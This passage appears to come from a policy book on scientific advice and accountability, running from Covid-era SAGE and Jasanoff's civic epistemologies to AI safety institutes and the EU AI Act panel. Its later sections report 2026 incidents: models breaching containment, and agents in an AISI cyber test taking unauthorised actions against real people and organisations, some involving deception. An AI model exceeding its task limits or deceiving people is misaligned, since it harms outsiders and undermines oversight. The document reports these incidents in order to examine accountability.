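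The Week's *Revealed* reported that Johnson sided with Sunak on 22 September. Johnson told people to work from home if they could and made pubs close at 10pm. The public did not learn what SAGE had advised until 12 October, when the government published the minutes. That evening Johnson defended a new system of local restrictions and again rejected a national lockdown. Less than three weeks later he announced one, which began on 5 November and lasted four weeks.

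The government justified its decision with draft "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which show how bad things could realistically become without countermeasures. Many people mistook them for forecasts. When the worst case did not happen, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for being wrong.

The Inquiry found that Johnson should have ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October. Its chair, Hallett, writes in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that this could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and "might conceivably" have avoided it. This finding is more cautious than the one about March, and Hallett does not estimate how many deaths a circuit breaker could have prevented.

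"Following the science" no longer described the policy well, although a prime minister is entitled to reject scientific advice because of the cost of following it, and Johnson did at least ask for other opinions on 20 September. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) argues that the government failed at critical times to adequately consider the evidence. That criticism fits the autumn much better than the spring, when the government and its scientists made many of the same mistakes.

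### What the Inquiry found about advice

Hallett objected that the slogan suggested that all scientists agreed and that science alone determined policy, although ministers also had to consider the economy, education and much else. The second objection is more serious because it concerns accountability. If scientists seem to have made a decision, voters do not know whom to blame for it. Hallett also thought that the slogan might have contributed to the abuse of scientists, some of whom received death threats.

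Vallance told the Inquiry that the phrase "following the science" "elided the advice with the policy". Johnson claimed to have seen its limits as early as 28 February 2020, but ministers kept using it for months. Bradley and Roussos suggest in *Following the Science* that politicians used it partly to avoid responsibility for decisions that might turn out badly.

Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister at the time, defended the process, saying that scientists had given advice and politicians had considered it and then decided. This may be a fair account of the meetings, but people watching a press conference could not see them. They saw ministers standing next to scientists, with nobody there to represent the other kinds of advice.

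Hallett prefers the phrase "informed by the science". This is more accurate, but a minister could use it almost as easily to avoid responsibility for a decision. She also recommends that governments publish economic and social advice as well as scientific advice, which would do more to show how ministers reached a decision. The UK Government (2026) agreed that openness is important but left the government of the day to judge whether publication might do harm.

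The Inquiry also found that ministers had not told SAGE clearly what they wanted to achieve or which measures they would refuse to consider. Medley said the government had kept important policy information from the modellers, according to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*. In Wales, the head of the government's science office asked what the strategy was and was told little more than "to reduce harm". An adviser given only that aim has to decide which harms matter most, a judgement ministers are supposed to make.

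SAGE's range of expertise was also too narrow. Vallance and Whitty had to find people quickly and tended to choose scientists they knew. Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling. Whitty warned that a group with every possible representative would be too large to debate the science properly. Hallett accepted this but still recommended a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications. The government already had a register and promised to improve it, but described open calls as a "longer-term ambition".

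On the whole, Hallett thought SAGE had worked well and had been right to report a consensus. She wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and to explain the main uncertainties. She also suggested that advisers offer ministers a menu of options, which is close to what Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend for climate assessments.

### Independent SAGE

David King, who had been chief scientific adviser under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, responded to the secrecy by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, in spring 2020. It had no official role. It broadcast its meetings, answered questions from journalists and the public, and told the government what to do. In July 2020 it called for a "zero COVID" strategy, which aimed to eliminate the virus from the country instead of keeping infections at a level that hospitals could manage.

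In Pielke's terms, the members of Independent SAGE were issue advocates who argued openly for zero COVID. Viewers who disagreed could see who supported the policy and hear their reasons. But epidemiology alone could not justify the policy, which would have required strict measures until cases were very low, and probably border controls afterwards. Its supporters also had to believe that the benefits were worth these restrictions. The name "Independent SAGE" may also have led some people to mistake one group's recommendation for a more honest version of the official science.

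Independent SAGE showed that scientists could discuss a crisis in public while it was still going on. Its effect on policy is harder to judge. The government had begun publishing SAGE's papers before the group existed, and it never adopted zero COVID.

### Sweden's expert agency

In Sweden, experts openly led the response. Swedish agencies are unusually independent because the constitution forbids ministers from telling them how to apply the law in individual cases. The Public Health Agency set the main policy direction, and Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, explained it at press conferences. Sweden banned large gatherings and moved teaching for older pupils online, but kept primary schools open and relied mostly on voluntary advice.

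The Swedish government appointed a Corona Commission under Mats Melin, a former president of the Supreme Administrative Court. The Commission delivered its final report in February 2022. It thought Sweden had been broadly right to rely on advice and personal responsibility and to avoid a general lockdown. It also found that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, and that the state had failed to protect elderly people in care homes.

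The Commission reached a conclusion much like Hallett's about the relationship between experts and politicians. It found that ministers had depended too heavily on a single agency, whose head was ultimately responsible for its assessments, and that the government should have taken charge from the start. The constitution only partly excused this, because the government as a whole can issue regulations and overrule an agency's general approach. Ministers became more willing to do so in the second wave.

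Swedes knew that the Public Health Agency had designed the policy, but they could not vote it out. In Britain, voters could not easily tell which decisions had been made by the politicians they could remove.

Death rates cannot show which advisory arrangement is better. By the end of 2020, Sweden had several times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Denmark, Norway or Finland, but its excess mortality over the first two years of the pandemic was among the lowest in Europe. These countries also differed in population, housing, care homes and luck, and a government with Britain's advisory system could have chosen Sweden's policies.

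### What British AI policy took from the pandemic

When the British government announced its taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, it said it had modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had led that taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister. It ordered doses of several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and in December 2020 Britain became the first country to start a vaccination programme. The AI taskforce was also led by an investor, Ian Hogarth, who reported directly to the prime minister, by then Rishi Sunak.

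The government modelled its AI taskforce on an organisation that bought and delivered vaccines, rather than on SAGE. This helps to explain how the taskforce hired specialists and started work so quickly. But clinical trials could show whether a vaccine worked, and the government could count the doses. There is no similar way to tell whether AISI, the AI taskforce's successor, has succeeded, because it mainly produces tests and advice. SAGE also gave advice, so it is the more useful precedent for AISI.

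People who worry about extreme risks from AI also compare them to pandemics. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Sunak quoted it in a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit. The comparison could be strengthened by Hallett's finding that February 2020 was "a lost month", because scientists had seen the warning signs and governments had not acted on them. If AI capabilities also grow exponentially, a government that waits for visible harm may again act too late.

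But the Inquiry studied a warning that came true, so anyone who takes lessons only from COVID-19 will learn much more about missed dangers than about false alarms. In July 2009, British planners published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and the virus killed fewer than 500 people in the country.

Evidence about the epidemic also arrived much faster than evidence about AI's worst risks is likely to. SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was wrong, but new hospital admissions and deaths exposed the mistake within weeks. AI testers can measure some things regularly, such as how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks, but no daily count could confirm or refute a forecast that people will lose control of AI. Advisers misjudged the speed of the epidemic even with daily data, so advisers on AI may make larger errors and take longer to notice them.

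Access to data differs too. The government could collect figures from public hospitals, and several universities could analyse the same figures and compare results. AISI needs companies' consent to test the most capable AI models before release, and a second team often cannot repeat the tests unless the model is open-weight.

The third difference is that SAGE advised during an emergency. Its members were mostly unpaid academics who worked very long hours, and ministers had legal powers to close pubs and schools within days. AISI has permanent, paid staff, so it has time to agree objectives with ministers, define its terms and publish its methods before a crisis. But ministers face no deadline for accepting or rejecting its advice, and the government could not simply order a company to withdraw a model the way it ordered people to stay at home.

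Some of SAGE's problems don't depend on these differences. Ministers left SAGE to guess how much disruption they would accept, and no minister appears to have told AISI how much risk from AI is tolerable. There was also no competent body to estimate the costs of SAGE's proposals. AI policy has a similar gap, because AISI studies dangers and the International AI Safety Report leaves out most of AI's benefits. A prime minister who received an urgent warning about a new model would need a separate estimate of what would be lost by delaying it, and would probably have as much trouble getting one as Johnson did.

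## How countries differ in accepting expert claims

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers spoke to the public beside two well-known scientists, while in Sweden a public agency led the response and explained it. Jasanoff, whose work on American advisory committees appeared earlier, calls such national habits civic epistemologies, meaning the settled ways in which a country's public tests and accepts claims to expert knowledge.

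Jasanoff introduced the idea of civic epistemology in *Designs on Nature* (2005), her book about biotechnology in Europe and the United States. Her short web page *Civic Epistemologies* describes it as how publics expect the state's knowledge "to be produced, tested, and put to use in decisionmaking". If she is right, a finding about AI could convince people in one country but not in another, even if both groups understand it equally well.

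### Three reasons to believe an expert

Advisers usually must go beyond settled facts, so the public needs some reason to trust their judgement. Jasanoff's *Judgment Under Siege* (2005) considers three reasons: the knowledge is sound, the expert has good judgement, or the institution has brought the right people together. She argues that the United States, Britain and Germany each rely mainly on one of these and neglect the others.

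Americans judge expert claims mainly by the knowledge behind them. They expect each side in a dispute to use science for its own purposes, so they test claims by challenging them openly, often in court. They like numbers and formal methods because these seem not to depend on who is speaking. Experts earn their standing through professional success. The weakness of this approach is that any sign of a stake in the outcome can discredit an expert, and Americans accuse experts of political bias far more often than people in other democracies do.

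In 2003 the White House budget office proposed stricter peer review for the science behind federal regulation. Jasanoff objected that regulatory science differs from university research, so officials could not simply review it the way universities do. The office narrowed its proposal in 2004 but kept the central idea, and cited her book only where it supported peer review. She concluded that talk of scientific integrity had hidden a political change in the relationship between regulators and the White House.

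The British rely more on individuals. They trust experts who have served the public for years and who seem able to see what any sensible person would see given the same facts. This works as long as people share an idea of common sense. Jasanoff blames the BSE disaster partly on this faith in a few respected people, who faced a problem too complex for them.

Germans trust an expert committee's conclusions because members who speak for different fields and parts of society reached them together. A typical committee includes all the recognised points of view, and legislation often specifies its membership in detail. But once a committee is supposed to contain every reasonable view, its members have little reason to listen to anyone outside it.

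### The evidence from biotechnology

Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares how the three countries dealt with abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified (GM) crops. The differences on three of these subjects were large at the time:

| Subject | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted reproduction | Private clinics mostly decided which services to offer | A national authority licensed clinics; courts would not enforce surrogacy agreements | The law banned surrogacy and allowed no more than three embryos, all of which had to be implanted |
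| Embryonic stem cells | Federal money only for cell lines that existed by August 2001 | Research allowed on embryos up to about 14 days old | No destruction of embryos for research, but scientists could import older cell lines |
| GM crops | Agencies used existing laws; farmers planted the crops widely | After a national debate, the government approved one crop and refused two | A 2004 law required a public register and made growers pay for contaminating other fields |

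The United States, Britain and Germany allowed fairly similar access to abortion in the early months of pregnancy but justified it differently. American courts treated abortion as a matter of personal liberty. British law left the decision largely to doctors. German law still classed abortion as a crime, because the constitution protected the embryo, but made exceptions for women who had received counselling. A country's civic epistemology may therefore be a better guide to how its government will defend a policy than to which policy it will choose.

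The comparison also shows why ranking countries by how much they like science isn't useful. Britain had the most permissive stem cell rules in Europe but was the most reluctant of the three to accept GM crops. Jasanoff's explanation is that the public trusted the authority that supervised embryo research but had lost faith in the agriculture ministry's experts after BSE.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't depend on a national style of reasoning. People anywhere might distrust a ministry that had just misled them about beef. Jasanoff's evidence also comes mostly from laws, court cases and policy debates, which reflect religion, party politics and lobbying as well as public views of experts. It is good evidence that governments justify decisions differently, but weaker evidence of differences in how their citizens judge expert claims.

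### Sixteen countries and one virus

COVID-19 allowed a broader comparison because every government faced the same threat at about the same time. *Comparative Covid Response* (Jasanoff, Hilgartner and colleagues, 2021) reports interim results from a project that began in April 2020. More than 60 researchers studied 16 countries: Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands in Europe; China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India in Asia; and the United States, Brazil and Australia. Teams from Indonesia, Peru and several African countries were affiliated with the project.

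A team in each country followed events in health, the economy and politics, according to Science Gallery Bengaluru's *Control, Consensus, Chaos*. The researchers then compared these accounts and found three patterns in the first year, which Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, describes with a model case for each:

- Control: the government responded coherently and largely kept the situation in hand in most or all of the three areas, as in Taiwan.
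- Consensus: people broadly agreed on what to do, but the measures caused considerable economic hardship, as in Germany.
- Chaos: people fought over both the goals and the measures in all three areas, as in the United States under Trump.

The German and American cases fit Jasanoff's earlier account, in which Germans seek agreement and Americans contest claims openly. But the types cannot explain why some countries did better, because the researchers defined the types partly by how well countries did. Taiwan counts as a control country partly because it controlled the epidemic, so saying that it succeeded because it was a control country would be circular.

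Devex's *Consensus or chaos?* reports that wider research on 23 countries identified trust as a key reason for the differences. Trust may well have helped people accept restrictions, but a government that protects its people well will also earn more trust, and a comparison of countries at one time can't easily separate the two effects.

The study's end date also matters. In January 2021 most people had not yet been vaccinated, and Sweden's record, for example, looked much better later. A study that ended a year later might have put some countries in different groups.

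### Problems with national types

Sorting countries into national types hides disagreements within each country. In the American stem cell dispute, President Bush opposed research that many members of his own party supported, and the House of Representatives voted 238 to 194 to allow more of it. A Democrat in Boston may judge an expert more like a voter in Hamburg than like a Republican in Texas. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of Jasanoff's book in Issues in Science and Technology, also notes that policymakers in all the countries invoked the authority of science for whatever they had decided to do.

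Countries also change over time. British policy on GM crops was fairly permissive at first, although British experts were more cautious than American ones about environmental effects. After the BSE scandal of 1996, the public turned against the crops. Within eight years Britain had set up a broad advisory commission and held a nationwide debate. Jasanoff called the debate an experiment that had not yet changed British institutions much. She may be right, but a theory of settled habits needs to explain how quickly people lost their trust. Some laws she compared have also changed. Germany legalised genetic tests on IVF embryos in limited cases in 2011, and the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

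The theory is also hard to test. Jasanoff describes the United States as eager for new biotechnology, so Bush's limits on stem cell research look like a counterexample. She replies that he was selling the idea of "life" to religious voters, and that this was itself market thinking. If both permission and restriction count as market thinking, no American policy could contradict the theory. Her other point, that many Republicans disagreed with Bush, is better, but it weakens the idea of a single national culture.

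Researchers could test this more fairly with an experiment that shows people in the United States, Britain and Germany the same finding about an AI model, such as that it can break into a small company's network. In each country, one group would see the test method and scores, another a statement by a respected scientist, and a third a unanimous report by a committee representing all the main interests. If Jasanoff is right, the scores should be most persuasive in the United States, the scientist in Britain and the committee in Germany. If people differed more by party or education than by country, the national types would be of little use.

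### The British and American AI institutes

The theory predicts that a British AI body would rely on trusted people with informal access to ministers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) fits this quite well. It is a technical unit inside a government department and depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. The institute called its central belief highly uncertain, so its letter to the prime minister carried weight because of who had written it.

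AISI recruited technical specialists and built its reputation on tests, which is closer to Jasanoff's account of the United States. Its staff did not earn their authority through long public service, as is traditional in Britain.

An American body would be expected to produce numbers and attract accusations of bias, and CAISI has done both. It belongs to NIST, an agency whose main work is measurement and standards, and its reports contain many scores. Before it was renamed, some critics accused it of serving effective altruism and others of serving censorship. NIST has also consulted the public on how to measure uplift, which fits a country where people expect to argue about methods.

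The theory explains the rest of CAISI's work less well. CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, and outsiders have little chance to contest what happens under them. The Commerce Department did not publish its directive on Fable 5 or the evidence for it, and by November CAISI had stopped publishing research. Americans may expect expert claims to be contested openly, but their government can avoid this by keeping the evidence secret.

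AISI and CAISI also published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, using one set of tests for both countries. They evidently could agree on a method despite differences in national culture. Those differences could still affect how people in each country receive the result, but nobody seems to have measured that.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU wrote its arrangements into law. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced that it had appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel under the AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The selection rules resemble the German approach. Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), every member state should have at least one expert on the panel and none may have more than three, provided that suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from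 the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Commission's published list includes experts from all 27 member states and 11 from countries such as Canada, China and the United States.

The EU panel does not include representatives of the interests involved, whereas a typical German committee would have them negotiate with the experts. Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Companies and campaigners belong to a separate Advisory Forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) reports that the forum elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views.

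The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert. The procedure has six steps:

1. Members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.
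2. They draft an alert, on their own initiative if they wish, with the facts, their reasons and a contact at the company.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel votes for it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
4. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has to evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to act. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks do not begin until it has a complete alert.
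5. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. If it wants to act, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states sit.
6. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk. One panel member becomes rapporteur and two others help to advise on these measures.

The experts can force the AI Office to make a decision, but they cannot choose the result, because Article 90 of the AI Act says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The first step involves a value judgement, since 31 people have to agree on how much suspicion is enough to trouble a company and the Commission. The fifth step could be more transparent. The AI Office has to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a company, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert.

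No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, partly because the panel started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts for the year before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But the Commission appointed no experts until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months of that period.

The panel has influenced enforcement in a less formal way. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which AI companies had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say when models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed afterwards.

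This is closer to the negotiation Jasanoff observed at the EPA than to experts issuing a warning from outside. It gave officials better questions without a panel vote, but it makes the panel's influence harder to see because outsiders cannot tell which questions came from the experts. An alert would have put a majority of the panel on record.

The AI Office also needs the panel's help. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 staff in the office's evaluation unit, fewer than the panel's 60 members. Some obstacles are legal rather than scientific. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, Euronews (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The panel's scientists could agree that such a model is dangerous without knowing whether the Commission has the power to act.

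### China and Japan

Jasanoff's 2005 comparison has no type for China or Japan. Her later COVID-19 study included both, but its three types describe how countries handled the pandemic, not how their people judge experts.

China's nearest equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies launched in February 2025. Chatbots for the public also have to meet state requirements. A technical standard from February 2024 tells developers to check that a chatbot refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, including some that go against "core socialist values".

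Like the American reports, the Chinese standard uses numbers, but the public has little room to contest what the state chose to measure. A score also depends heavily on who sets the test. CAISI marked models down for repeating the Communist Party's narratives, while under the Chinese standard models lose marks for failing to refuse questions that challenge the party's values. A chatbot that follows the Chinese standard could do well on that test and badly on CAISI's, and both scores could be accurate.

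The design of an AI safety institute is poor evidence of how a country's people decide what to believe. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, with several ministries involved. The institute publishes guides for companies on testing their systems, and Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and contains no fines. This approach might reflect a Japanese preference for agreement between officials and industry, but Britain and the United States also started with voluntary cooperation, probably because all three governments wanted access to models without scaring off investors.

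### One report for many publics

An international panel has to convince people who may have different reasons for believing experts. The UN Panel offers something to each of the three publics Jasanoff describes: reviews of published research for Americans, famous co-chairs for Britons, and a membership balanced by region and gender for Germans. Her theory also suggests that, when looking for faults, Americans would ask who pays the members, Britons whether the co-chairs have sound judgement, and Germans which views are missing.

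These demands can conflict. If the Panel debated in public, as some people expect, its members might find it harder to reach the agreement that others expect. A bigger panel would represent more countries but have more trouble examining a technical claim closely.

Some disagreements are about the subject or the institution more than about how people test evidence. The American delegate who opposed the Panel mainly disputed the UN's right to deal with AI governance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays reports that President Trump dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", while the EU supported a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. A more representative panel or better statistics would be unlikely to persuade a government that objects on either of these grounds.

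Governments that are willing to listen don't all have to believe a finding for the same reason, just as the three countries in Jasanoff's study allowed abortion on different grounds. American officials might accept a warning about a model because CAISI had repeated the test, British ministers because AISI's staff vouched for it, and EU governments because a panel with experts from every member state had voted for an alert. The UN Panel could make this easier by describing its evidence in enough detail for national bodies to check it. Countries without an institute would still have to trust someone else's judgement or ask a neighbouring country.

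This only works if the national checks are separate. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel. Having one respected scientist on all three helps them share knowledge quickly. But if all three gave the same warning, a sceptical government could reasonably doubt that it had heard three independent opinions.

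## Who answers for advice, and how its values can be made visible

When a government acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong, its politicians can say they followed the experts, and the experts can say they only gave advice. Both may be telling the truth, but this leaves an accountability gap, because nobody defends the value judgements that turned the advice into policy, such as how much danger was acceptable or how much evidence was enough.

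The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens's widely used 2007 definition says that people are accountable if they have to explain and justify what they did to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question them, judge them and perhaps impose consequences. By this definition, advisers and ministers can each be accountable for their own part of a decision while nobody is accountable for a judgement that falls between the two parts. The Covid-19 Inquiry found this gap when it asked who had weighed the harm of a short lockdown against the harm of waiting.

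Andy Burnham's four principles for AI could end up in the same position. If they prove too strict, Burnham can cite the letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the institute can reply that the passages he read to the committee contained no recommendations.

### The L'Aquila trial

Italian prosecutors tried to hold advisers to account under criminal law after an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents by predicting a major earthquake. On 31 March the Major Risks Commission, a government advisory committee, met in L'Aquila to discuss the danger.

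A few hours before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, recorded a television interview. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, he said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were releasing energy. Eos reported that most experts consider this false. The interview aired after the meeting, so viewers could easily mistake it for the commission's conclusion.

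In October 2012 a judge, Marco Billi, sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers to six years in prison for manslaughter. He convicted them for assessing the risk carelessly and giving the public false reassurance, though many scientists believed he had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L’Aquila Earthquake Trial* that Billi agreed nobody can predict an earthquake, and reasoned that nobody can therefore predict that there will not be one.

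Billi also had to connect the reassurance to particular deaths. Some residents had always gone outdoors after a tremor, and relatives testified about whether the victims had stopped doing so after hearing about the meeting. Billi blamed the defendants for 29 deaths, but not for others, such as that of an elderly woman whose roof fell in too quickly for her to escape.

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. They agreed that official reassurances had persuaded some victims to stay indoors, but held De Bernardinis solely responsible for those reassurances (Cartlidge 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). They thought the court should have judged the experts by the science of the time, which they believed gave no reason to think the tremors had made a major earthquake more likely. The seismologist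 Francesco Mulargia called that view "scientifically false". He said that although 99 out of 100 swarms of tremors do not lead to a major earthquake, a swarm is still an important warning sign.

Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

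The final result resembles the division that AI bodies describe, in which scientists answer for the science and officials for what they do with it. But neither verdict settled how large a risk would have justified sending people outdoors. If the chance of a major earthquake was 1%, a warning is justified under the warning formula when a missed earthquake is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone comparing a few nights in a car with the risk of death would probably think it was that much worse, but a mayor who had to empty a town for weeks might not. Residents had been making this choice themselves until De Bernardinis made it for them and presented it as a scientific finding.

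The experts had not written what De Bernardinis said, but their meeting lent him authority. In a wiretapped call, his superior, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the acquittals were right, but added that scientists "need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated", according to Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed*. An AI institute could take that responsibility by publicly correcting a minister who overstates its findings, though its staff might need unusual courage to contradict their own department.

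Prosecution is a crude way to make advisers careful. The seismologist Ian Main said that fear of it "would discourage giving honest opinion", and advisers who fear prison can protect themselves by always giving a warning. Clearer instructions might have done more good. The law under which Billi convicted the experts made them responsible for "prediction" without clearly defining the term. Italy rewrote the passage in May 2012, and Scotti thinks the new wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction.

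### Who can question the AI bodies

Politicians, auditors, journalists and judges have some power to question AI bodies:

| Means | AISI | CAISI | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Parliamentary committees question ministers and officials | Congressional committees question officials and can issue subpoenas | The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year |
| Audit | National Audit Office, through the parent department | Government Accountability Office and the Commerce Department's inspector general | UN auditors can examine money and administration |
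| Requests for records | Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Freedom of Information Act 1966 | No freedom-of-information law |
| Courts | Can review government decisions | Can review final decisions by agencies | The UN has immunity from lawsuits |
| US Federal Advisory Committee Act | Does not apply | Applies to committees of outside advisers, but not to its own staff | Does not apply |

The powers of parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office rarely extend to the value judgements in scientific advice. Under British government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak on behalf of their ministers. AISI officials can therefore explain how they tested a model, but they are not supposed to tell the committee that the minister accepts too much risk. The National Audit Office can check whether the institute spends its money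 well, but the National Audit Act 1983 does not allow it to question the merits of a policy's objectives.

American legislators can also question people outside government. On 30 September 2026 the president of the evaluator METR testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. In Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, he told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done. METR could help them understand the break-in at Hugging Face, but as a private organisation it does not answer to voters for its judgements.

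Anyone can ask AISI or CAISI for records, although much of what they hold may be exempt. British officials can withhold information to protect national security, commercial interests or policies still under development. In these cases they must also consider whether the public interest favours disclosure, and an applicant who disagrees with their decision can go to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. American exemptions cover classified material, confidential business information and internal discussions before a decision. The institutes also have a practical reason for caution, because a company might end its voluntary agreement with them if its secrets became public.

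Courts usually review decisions, not the advice behind them. In 1993 a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report classified second-hand tobacco smoke as a cause of cancer in people. Tobacco companies sued, partly because the agency had used 90% confidence intervals where it normally used 95%, which made it easier to find an effect. A district judge largely agreed with them in 1998, but an appeal court dismissed the case in 2002 because the report only gave information and had no legal force. The EPA's choice of a standard of proof was a value judgement about which error was worse, but it was therefore not open to review. A Chinese developer that wanted to challenge a CAISI evaluation in court would face the same obstacle.

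The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory committees to include a fair balance of viewpoints and to hold most of their meetings in public, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees. The outside experts who reviewed the evidence on carbon monoxide therefore had to debate it in public, while the CAISI staff who chose which Chinese state narratives to test for had no such obligation. If CAISI set up a committee of outside experts to advise it on such choices, the Act would normally apply.

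### AISI's account of its own failure

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had to explain a mistake of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity test 122 times on several models, and in ten runs AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In some cases they tried to deceive people. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and published its account a week later. By contrast, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reported that OpenAI appeared to have known about another incident for many months before disclosing it.

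AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to test what the models could really do. It wrote that this trade-off "was judged to be acceptable" for earlier models, and that it had not revisited the judgement quickly enough as models improved. This was an unusually frank admission that the technical set-up rested on a value judgement, in which the institute weighed an accurate test against a risk to strangers who had no say. But its public summary did not name the person or team who had accepted the risk, or explain how much risk they had thought acceptable.

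The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, and that it could resume most of its testing. Three weeks later AISI (2026) published an analysis of why the main model had ignored the limits of its task. Anthropic, which made the model, did a separate analysis.

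AISI did well on the first part of Bovens's definition, because it explained itself quickly and in detail. It did less well on the second, because it wrote the account, chose the remedies and described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a judgement that would carry more weight from somebody else. It planned an independent review by METR, though in August the two were still working out what the review would cover. METR can judge whether the precautions were adequate, but only ministers and Parliament can decide how much risk a public body may impose on strangers to improve its tests.

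### If testers could stop a model

An institute that can only report its findings can leave that kind of decision to ministers, but this would be harder if it could stop a company from training or releasing a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI. Under this plan, the government could block training it considered too risky.

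Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already responded to an earlier version by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. Karpf supports regulation but does not want the industry to police itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought the prospects for legislation might improve when the Democrats took control of Congress in January.

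Anyone with the power to block models would have to set a standard of proof. At present CAISI can report that a model is "probably" the most capable of its kind and let readers draw their own conclusions, but an official signing an order would have to decide whether "probably" is enough. The company would want to know the reasons and could challenge them in court, because an order, unlike the EPA's tobacco report, has legal force. Formal power could therefore make the value judgement easier to question than it is now.

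A decision to block a model's release could rest on tests of the finished model, but a decision to block training would have to rest on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. The weaker the evidence, the more the decision depends on how officials weigh the harm of allowing a dangerous model against the harm of blocking a safe one.

Testers with this power might also become too cautious, because victims of a dangerous model they approved can complain to newspapers and Parliament, while patients whom a blocked model might have helped will never know. Economists have long made this criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pressure from companies, or from ministers who want economic growth, could instead make testers too lenient.

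One solution is for testers to publish the finding and for a minister or a separate regulator to sign the order and give reasons. Similarly, when the FDA's commissioner overruled the scientific board on aspartame, it was clear whose decision it was. But the testers would still feel some of the pressure. If the word "unsafe" in a report could lead to an order, companies and ministers would argue over the word, as governments argue over the summaries of climate reports.

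### Making the judgement visible

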